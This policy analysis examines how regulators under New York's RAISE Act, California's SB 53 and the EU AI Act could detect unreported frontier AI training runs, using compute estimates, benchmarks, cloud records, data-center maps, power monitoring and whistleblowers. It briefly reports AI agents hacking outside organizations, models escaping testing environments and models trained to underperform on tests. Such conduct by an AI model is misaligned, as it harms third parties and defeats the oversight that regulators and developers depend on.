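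New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act much closer to California's SB 53 and gave it the same definition of a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and must state whether it involved internal use.

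The RAISE Act also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details, and its ownership if it is privately or closely held. New York will therefore have a list of companies, but not of training runs. A developer that trained a model in Texas and never used it in New York might not have to file.

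The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Other violations can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. According to the National Law Review, the law also prohibits knowingly false or misleading statements and omissions in the documents it requires. That prohibition would not cover a false compute figure if no document had to contain one.

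New York could add that requirement later. The amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office within the department will oversee developers. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can sue over violations, but the law sets up no routine audits of what developers submit.

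In mid-2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the first two laws and warns that federal action could challenge or override some state AI laws.

### A federal rule that came and went

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required more reporting about training than either state law. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

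The order also required companies to report the location and capacity of very large computing clusters. One criterion was a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Officials could have compared these reports with those on training runs and asked the owner of a huge cluster why nobody had reported a run on it. No current US law covered here gives regulators similar figures to compare.

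In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that the reports be quarterly and cover any activity planned for the next six months. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that federal transparency was still voluntary and that lawmakers had little insight into unreleased models.

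Several bills would change this, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Five days later, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

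Most of the other proposals focus on release:

- Warner's earlier Secure A.I. Development Act would make developers register frontier models and give the National Security Agency access to them at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The text from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines these models by how well they perform dangerous tasks, not by compute.
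- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal propose mandatory testing by the Energy Department before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that this bill does use a compute threshold.
- In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan propose independent audits and transparency reports for large developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Their June draft of a broader bill would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported.

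Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress may be more willing to act.

### When a secret run is legal

A regulator can audit a filing only if someone had a duty to file it. The table compares the duties for training a model with those for releasing it or using it only inside the company.

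| | Planning or training | Release | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Documentation, plus risk duties above the threshold | Disputed |
| SB 53 | No notice of the run | Transparency report | Large developers send risk summaries to the state |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers file a company statement | Transparency report | Large developers need plans and risk reports |
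| 2023 executive order, revoked | Reports on current and planned runs above 10^26 operations | No separate notice | Same reports as for other models |

The EU entry for internal use is uncertain because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that never plans to release a model in the EU could argue that it is not a provider and does not have to give notice. The Act's preamble supports this argument for purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But if a developer uses an unreleased model to write much of the code behind its public chatbot, lawyers could argue for or against a duty to give notice.

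*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that developers never release. The question became urgent after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI later disclosed that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

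The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills the gap. Like the two state laws, it calls for plans and risk reports on internal use, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code. The paper adds that developers typically use their best models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

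In the United States, some very large runs could legally stay secret. Suppose a California start-up has billions of dollars from investors but only $200 million in revenue. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only internally. The start-up is a frontier developer under SB 53, but not a large one, so the law does not require a framework or risk summaries from it. Because it does not release the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report either. It would have to contact the state only if a critical safety incident occurred.

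The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, whatever their revenue. The final version replaced that test with California's revenue test, which makes a company's size easy to establish but exempts rich start-ups with few sales.

An established company could also train a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model for its own use without any duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the run is below their threshold. If a detector correctly flagged either run, the developer still might not have broken any law. Before investigating an unreported run, a regulator therefore has to establish which law, if any, required the developer to report it.

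### Whom the AI Office questioned first

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as confirming that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mills gives the date as September 1, but that is probably when later news coverage appeared.

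The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security. Mätzler also notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

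For the copyright questions, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. This is a simple rule based on a visible omission, much as OSHA inspects employers that fail to send an injury summary. The Commission did not choose the companies at random, and there is no sign that it scored them. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reports that most requests went to companies with no such informal contact.

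This was a reasonable way to fill gaps in what the office knew, but it differed from selecting by risk, because the developers with the most capable models were also the most likely to be in regular contact with the office already. A developer can cooperate fully in meetings about one model without mentioning another, so regular contact is weak evidence that it has reported every training run.

The Commission did not name the companies in the August group, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent both companies requests after their agents hacked outside organizations. The office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked for more information in November,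 including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In this case, the office selected the companies after incidents were already known.

None of the public accounts lists training compute among the August questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, monitoring after release, and copyright. Borak mentions questions about how companies train their models, but these may have concerned training data. The Commission has not published the full questionnaires, which may have included a question about compute. Mätzler writes that the office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and they could hardly do that without estimating compute.

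### Who would check a compute figure?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports these figures from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also provides support.

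The safety unit has forty people for a few dozen companies, far more staff per company than a tax agency has per taxpayer. But the unit also has to assess how developers manage risk, and there is no public figure for how many of its staff could check a training log or a cloud bill. Without such checks, the unit has to trust developers to keep accurate compute records.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. The signatories want stricter enforcement, so they have a reason to stress the gap, but the Act supports their point. A provider decides whether its own model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, and it does not have to send a notice if it decides that the model has not.

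## What evidence could reveal an undisclosed training run?

Which evidence is useful depends on how the developer failed to report. If it filed but understated its compute, a regulator can check whether the figures in the filing agree with each other, with the model's performance and with a cloud provider's records. If it filed nothing, the regulator has to start from outside evidence, such as chip sales, satellite images or an employee's tip. Most of this evidence is precise enough to justify questioning the developer, but not to prove that a run passed the reporting threshold.

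| Evidence | What it measures | Who holds it | Problem it addresses | Can the AI Office use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compute estimates for one run | Whether the developer's own figures agree | The developer | Under-reporting | Yes, on request |
| Benchmark results | How much compute the model probably needed | Anyone who can test the model | Both, after release | Yes |
| Cloud records | Chips rented and hours used | Cloud providers | Both | Only if someone volunteers them |
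| Chip sales and cluster maps | Who has enough hardware for a large run | Chipmakers, outside researchers | Mainly non-filing | Public estimates only |
| Power draw | Whether a site is probably training a model | Whoever owns the meter | Non-filing | No |
| Whistleblowers | What an insider knows | Employees | Both | Yes |

### Two estimates of the same run

The hardware-based estimate in the earlier examples multiplies chips, peak speed, utilization (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) and time. A second estimate uses the design of the model:

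Parameter-based estimate = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which add up to the 6 in the formula. The formula is simple but accurate. Erben and colleagues use it to calculate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, only about 6 percent less than a much more detailed calculation gives.

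Suppose a developer reports a model with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 training tokens. The parameter-based estimate is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. But the developer's records show that training used 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 60 days at 40 percent utilization. The hardware-based estimate is therefore about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 5.5 times as much and well above the threshold.

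This gap is larger than the factor of two by which honest estimates can differ, but smaller than the tenfold threshold that Erben and colleagues set. It is worth asking about, but by their standard it isn't evidence of a violation.

Low utilization is an obvious explanation to check first. Language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 percent of peak speed. At 20 percent, the hardware-based estimate would still be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the other figure. The two would match only if utilization were about 7 percent. There are several other innocent explanations:

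- The model may have gone through its training data more than once. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI compute, multiplies the parameter-based figure by the number of passes. Three passes would raise it to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- The developer may have copied the wrong chip speed. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nvidia usually advertises speeds with "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure but doesn't apply to most uses. Making both mistakes would inflate the hardware-based estimate fourfold.
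- The chips may have spent part of the 60 days on experiments, abandoned versions of the model or customers' questions. If several jobs share a chip, its utilization figures do not show how much each job used.
- The training method may need more operations than the simple formula assumes, for example because the model tries out many possible answers before each adjustment, or because it learns from very long texts.

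Developers may also disagree about what counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include nearly everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded versions, machine-written training data and any "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns from. They would even count multiplications by zero, since the chips carry them out. Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded versions and most machine-written data, although the AI Act's preamble lists generating such data among the activities that count.

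A broad count is harder to carry out because research for one model often helps the next, but a narrow count lets a developer move work into excluded categories. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1.

The regulator therefore has to specify which compute counts toward the reported total before it can treat a gap as suspicious. Otherwise, two honest developers with identical runs could report very different totals. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemized report in which the developer explains each estimate and exclusion. An auditor could then see whether the missing 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the example went to experiments or to the model.

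The regulator could make a third estimate from energy use. By Epoch AI's formula, 16,000 chips drawing 700 watts each, together with their servers and cooling, would use at most about 32 gigawatt-hours in 60 days, but only about 6 in 11 days, the length of run that would match the parameter-based estimate.

A developer could falsify all three figures so that they agree, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own numbers cannot expose fraud of this kind. The method therefore works best against mistakes and careless lies. It requires few resources, and the AI Office already has the power to request most of the inputs.

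### Working backward from test scores

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders such as regulators can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, without asking for any records. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, and models trained with more compute tend to score higher on them. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models whose reported compute is clearly below the threshold. A model that performs unusually well for its reported compute would get a closer look.

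Epoch AI used this method to search for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its researchers collected the benchmark scores of models with known compute and fitted a curve for each benchmark. They then used the curves to estimate the compute of other models, taking the median across benchmarks. They tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and comparing the estimates with the true figures.

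| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Across all tests, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. Errors like these can mislead a regulator. For example, the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was above the EU threshold, although the model's true compute was below it.

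To be fairly sure that a model had passed 10^25 FLOP, a regulator would need a benchmark estimate of around 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not be enough on its own. The method is more useful when the developer has left a great deal of compute out of its report. If the model in the earlier example used 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate off by up to the average factor would fall between 1.5 × 10^25 and 7.3 × 10^25, clearly above the reported 6 × 10^24.

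The estimates also go out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, estimates that algorithms are becoming more efficient somewhat faster than earlier research suggested. A curve based on old models would therefore overestimate the training compute of new ones and could flag a developer for being efficient. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by comparing only with models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others.

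A regulator could update the curves with compute figures from new filings, but if several developers understated their compute, the curves would make such understatements look normal. The IRS has a similar problem when it builds DIF from audits that missed hidden income.

Benchmark scores are also harder to interpret for reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a question before answering. A high score may reflect that extra compute as much as training. Epoch AI does not use benchmark estimates for these models, including OpenAI's o1. For image and video models, which have no standard benchmarks, its researchers instead compared users' preferences and the developers' resources.

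By mid-2025, when its list ends, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out. Two fifths of these 55 models were therefore in doubt, even though Epoch also used hardware details and company statements where it could find them.

Developers can also train a model to do badly on a test, as Erben and colleagues warn. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders can't test it unless the company gives them access.

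### What a cloud provider can confirm

Cloud records are the closest AI equivalent to an employer's wage report to the IRS. A provider's bills show which customer rented which chips and for how long, and the provider may also know how the chips were connected. If one customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for two months, Erben and colleagues would treat that as evidence of a large training run.

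In the earlier example, a bill for 16,000 chips over 60 days would show that the customer had enough computing power to exceed the EU threshold, even at 20 percent utilization. The chips could have performed 1.7 × 10^25 operations at that rate and about 5 × 10^25 at 60 percent. These totals are upper limits for any single run, because the bill does not show whether the customer trained one model or twenty. Measuring data traffic between chips could narrow this down, but the provider would have to look more closely at what its customer was doing, and providers may resist that to protect customers' secrets.

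A regulator could use the records in two ways:

- To check a filing, it could ask the provider to confirm the number of chips and the dates.
- To look for non-filers, it could require providers to identify every customer that rents more than a certain amount of compute, as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. The provider might also have to record who owns the customer and what the compute is for.

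The second method would give the regulator a list of possible non-filers, much like the IRS's list of people who earned wages but filed no tax return. President Biden's revoked order took a step in this direction by requiring US cloud providers to identify foreign customers that used their chips to train highly capable models.

These records would cover some leading developers much better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that their parent companies own, so the owners' records would add little as a check on what the developers report.

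The regulator would have to ask only a small number of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Smaller providers matter too, because a developer could rent from several companies and each would see only part of the developer's total compute use.

The main obstacle is legal, because about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe and the EU would need either the cooperation of other governments or the power to enforce its rules abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud providers to confirm their figures. This would give honest developers an inexpensive way to support their filings. The AI Office could then prioritize checking developers that declined, although a developer might decline only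 because of a confidentiality clause.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter approach, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud providers would check for that notice before renting out enough chips to train one. This would prevent some unreported runs instead of detecting them later. But it would not stop developers that own their chips, and others could rent in countries that did not take part.

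### Counting chips and mapping data centers

For developers that own their chips, a regulator could start with sales. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip vendors to disclose large transactions. Without such a rule, outsiders must rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI used these sources to build a sales database and put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. One H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

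Epoch AI also estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses. At the end of 2025, the estimates ranged from about 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI. Some are very uncertain. For example, Google DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses.

Given these totals, all five could easily pass the thresholds. In the unrealistic case that all of OpenAI's chips had worked on one run at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed, they would have reached 10^25 FLOP in about two hours. Capacity alone is poor evidence against a frontier developer, because it can use the same chips to serve customers or run thousands of small experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs.

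Computing capacity is more revealing when it belongs to a company that nobody thought was training large models. To find such companies, a regulator could map the world's large clusters, which are groups of connected chips. Epoch AI already publishes such a map, which in late November 2026 covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100 chips.

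Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on December 3, 2026, the map covered 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Public coverage has grown quickly from about 15 percent in the first version, which had only 13 sites, all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

The researchers find sites through news reports, building permits and satellite images. AI data centers produce so much heat that most have rows of cooling units outside. The researchers count and measure the fans on these units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power its computers use. They then work out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time and how many of them that power could run.

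The power estimates are fairly accurate. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At a Google site in Omaha, the fan count implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Estimates of computing performance are less certain, because the researchers often have to infer the type of chip.

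The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says satellite images are valuable because they do not depend on what companies choose to publish. They are particularly useful in countries with few public permits. Epoch AI used images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Such cases are still rare. Only three of the 86 sites on an earlier version of the map were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*.

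A map of the largest data centers could miss a cluster big enough to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or even the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York. Epoch AI warns that it can easily miss data centers below 100 megawatts. About 3,200 of the chips assumed in the earlier example could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and by Epoch AI's power formula they would need only about 4.4 megawatts. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 44 megawatts.

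A map also does not show what a site is for. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company uses a data center, or how much of it, because rental deals are secret. Most large clusters are probably not training frontier models at any given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the labs at Google and Meta used perhaps another 15 percent. Much of the rest ran cloud services, recommendation systems and other software. A regulator that finds an unfamiliar cluster therefore has reason to ask the owner who uses it.

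### The rhythm of training in a site's power draw

A power meter could show what kind of work a cluster is doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate for a fraction of a second, then exchange results before the next step. Their power draw falls by roughly 30 percent during the exchange. The cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's electricity use has a regular rhythm. Electricity use usually has no such rhythm when chips are answering users' questions, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

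*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm. The rhythm drifts, for example when one overheated chip slows down all the others. To allow for this, the detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency, and looks for a strong rhythm that changes speed only gradually from one piece to the next. Researchers have used similar methods to follow submarines by sonar and to search for gravitational waves.

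They tested the detector on simulated data centers. Some mainly trained a large model, and others mainly answered users' questions. Both kinds also ran a few small training jobs in the background.

| Simulated case | Observation time | Detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | Five minutes | At least 96% | 1% |
| Strongest concealment tested | Five minutes | 27% | 1% |
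| Strongest concealment tested | One day | 87% | 0.1% |

With moderate drift, a standard test for a fixed rhythm detected only 23 percent of the training runs, while the new method, which follows the drift, detected all of them. The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the method would have detected only a third of the runs.

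The one-day test combined evidence from consecutive five-minute periods. Judging each period separately, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would produce about three false alarms a day at a single site. Longer observation also helped to catch operators that tried to hide. Of eight kinds of concealment, only one hid a large share of the five-minute periods from the detector. The one-day test still caught 87 percent of the runs that used the most effective version of it. Most of the other 13 percent would probably have escaped this test however long it continued.

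In small-scale training, hiding also increased the compute needed to reach the same performance, by 93 percent for the most effective version and by 267 percent for another. With a 93 percent increase, the 60-day run in the earlier example would take about 116 days. But the researchers measured that increase on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the one in the example. They do not know whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model or whether someone could find a way to hide that uses less compute.

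The detection rates are uncertain too, because the researchers had no measurements from a real data center. They simulated training from published descriptions of its power use, but they built their own model of how a site's power draw varies when its chips are answering users' questions, and did not check it against real data. They also considered only training in which the chips work in step. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw to protect the electricity grid could weaken the signal, and the regulator would then need a meter closer to the chips.

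Some ordinary work has a similar rhythm. A company processing a large batch of documents with an existing model may repeat the same steps at regular intervals, and the chips' power controls can produce a steady fluctuation. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each site, although an operator that knew the list could try to exploit it.

A more basic problem is that the EU and US laws depend on the size of a run, which the detector does not measure. At a site where a developer openly trains models, the detector would find training almost every day and add no useful information. It would be more useful at a site that its owner says is used only to answer users' questions, or under an international agreement that banned large runs. Even in those cases, the regulator would need other records to find out how much compute a run had used.

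Sensors closer to the chips can be more precise. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cable distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. But a regulator would have to install such probes inside the servers, while it could attach a facility meter to an incoming cable without trusting the operator's equipment. None of the laws now in force in the EU, California or New York appears to require either device.

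### When an employee comes forward

An employee can report both an understated figure and a run that the developer never declared. People who might know include engineers at the developer and staff at its cloud provider. Erben and colleagues recommend letting both groups report anonymously and protecting those who give their names from retaliation. They leave open whether the EU's general whistleblower directive, which the AI Act already applies to breaches of its rules, is enough for compute reporting.

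Tips vary in quality more than measurements do. A rumor about a secret model is of little use to a regulator, but an engineer who can name the cluster, the dates and the number of chips gives it enough to estimate the compute and demand the matching logs. An honest employee can still be wrong, for example by mistaking a series of experiments for one large run. People who know about an unreported run may also not come forward, so the absence of tips does not show that developers have reported everything.

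Whistleblowers matter most when a developer trains a model on its own chips and uses it only inside the company. There may then be no filing to compare, no public model to test and no separate cloud provider to ask. A map might show that the developer has a suitable cluster, but only someone with inside knowledge could say that a particular run took place.

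## How many flags would be false alarms?

The share of flags that are false alarms depends mostly on how many developers are breaking the rules, which nobody knows. If 40 percent of filings contain a violation, about 16 percent of the flags from a fairly good risk score will be false alarms. If only 1 percent do, more than nine in ten flags from the same score will be. Continuous monitoring of data centers adds to the problem, because even a detector with a very low error rate will produce frequent false alarms when it runs every day at hundreds of sites.

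### From base rate to precision

A flag can fall on a violator or on a compliant filer. The share of all filings that are flagged violations is the base rate times the sensitivity. The share that are flagged but compliant is the rest of the filings times the false-positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

Precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

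This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, applied to flags.

Suppose a regulator receives 200 filings and uses a score with 80 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false-positive rate. These figures and both base rates in the table are assumptions.

| | 40% in violation | 1% in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Filings in violation | 80 | 2 |
| Violations flagged | 64 | 1.6 |
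| Compliant filings | 120 | 198 |
| Compliant filings flagged | 12 | 19.8 |
| All flags | 76 | 21.4 |
| Precision | 84% | 7.5% |

The 1.6 is an average. In any one year, the score would most likely catch both violators, and it would miss both about 4 percent of the time.

A tax agency can manage with a mediocre score because errors on complicated returns are common. In the audits that TIGTA compared, 88 percent of DIF selections and 87 percent of random ones led to a change, so DIF multiplied the odds of finding an error by only about 1.1, although the errors it found were larger. If a score that weak were used to find violations with a base rate of 1 percent, about 1.1 percent of its flags would be real violations.

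The score in the table is much stronger. At a 1 percent base rate, audits selected with it would still find violations 7.5 times as often as random audits. That might be enough to decide whom to ask a routine question, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.8 percent for half the flags to be correct at that base rate. It would also be hard to show that a score was this accurate. The regulator would need to test it on about 370 compliant filings, even if it flagged none of them, to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.8 percent. At 200 filings a year, collecting that many would take almost two years.

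### Small sites among a million buildings

Flags based on electricity data are one example of how much the false-positive rate matters. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a developer that splits a training run among many small sites. A draft treaty would let a site with up to 16 H100 chips go unregistered. A site with 16 chips would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American households. The developer would need about 130 such sites to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years.

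About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. Most businesses use much less power at night, so a load that stays flat overnight is suspicious. Parshall gives two estimates of the share of ordinary buildings with a load this flat. It was 0.8 percent (6 of 796 buildings) in a collection of real meter data, and about 0.002 percent in a computer model meant to represent the national building stock.

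Both estimates are for buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts. Suppose they also hold for all 943,000 buildings, and that a search for flat loads would flag all 130 hidden sites.

| Ordinary buildings with a flat load | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (measured sample) | About 7,500 | 1.7% |
| 0.002% (national model) | About 19 | 87% |

The same search could therefore be nearly useless or very good. The measured buildings are not a representative sample, and a model may leave out the unusual buildings that cause false alarms. A regulator would have to measure the false-alarm rate in a random sample before relying on these flags.

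A flat load would also be much less obvious if the developer put its chips behind the meter of a large factory or office building. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites use enough power to hide a 16-chip cluster. If inspectors visited about 2,650 of these sites at random each year for two years, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 clusters. On average, they would find a cluster on about three of the 5,300 visits, but finding one could be enough to expose the whole run.

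The method works less well for smaller runs because they need fewer sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would need only about 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of detection. That is close to the 30,000 inspections OSHA carries out. These figures assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right building.

### Detectors that run every day

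Suppose a regulator put power meters at 500 data centers to look for the pattern of power use typical of training, and each meter had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per day. Over a year, the meters would produce about 180 false alarms (500 × 365 × 0.001 = 182.5). If one site started a hidden training run and its meter caught it, less than 1 percent of the alarms would be correct.

Kimpson and colleagues set the 0.1 percent rate as the target for their day-long test. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 percent. With so few alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.44 percent, or 90 to 800 false alarms a year at 500 sites.

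Testing each five-minute reading separately would produce far more false alarms. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, each site would have almost three a day, and all 500 sites together would have more than 1,400 a day.

The day-long test avoids this by combining the readings. It also keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 0.1 percent, however long it runs. If the regulator started the test once at each of the 500 sites and never restarted it, the regulator should expect at most half a false alarm in total. But the test multiplies the evidence from successive readings, and the running product tends to shrink during harmless work. After six months of harmless work, a new training run would have to make up for all that shrinkage before it triggered an alarm. Restarting the test every day avoids this but brings back the 180 false alarms a year.

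### When repeated flags share a cause

A regulator could also wait for several flags in a row. If each five-minute reading has a 1 percent chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, the chance of three false flags in a row is one in a million. A site would have such a false alarm about once in ten years. Across 500 sites, there would be about 50 a year, compared with more than 500,000 single false flags.

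This works for random noise but not for a harmless job that resembles training. If the rhythm of an overnight batch job causes one flag, it will probably cause the next two as well. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real site could be more correlated than in their simulation, for example because the same background work continues for weeks.

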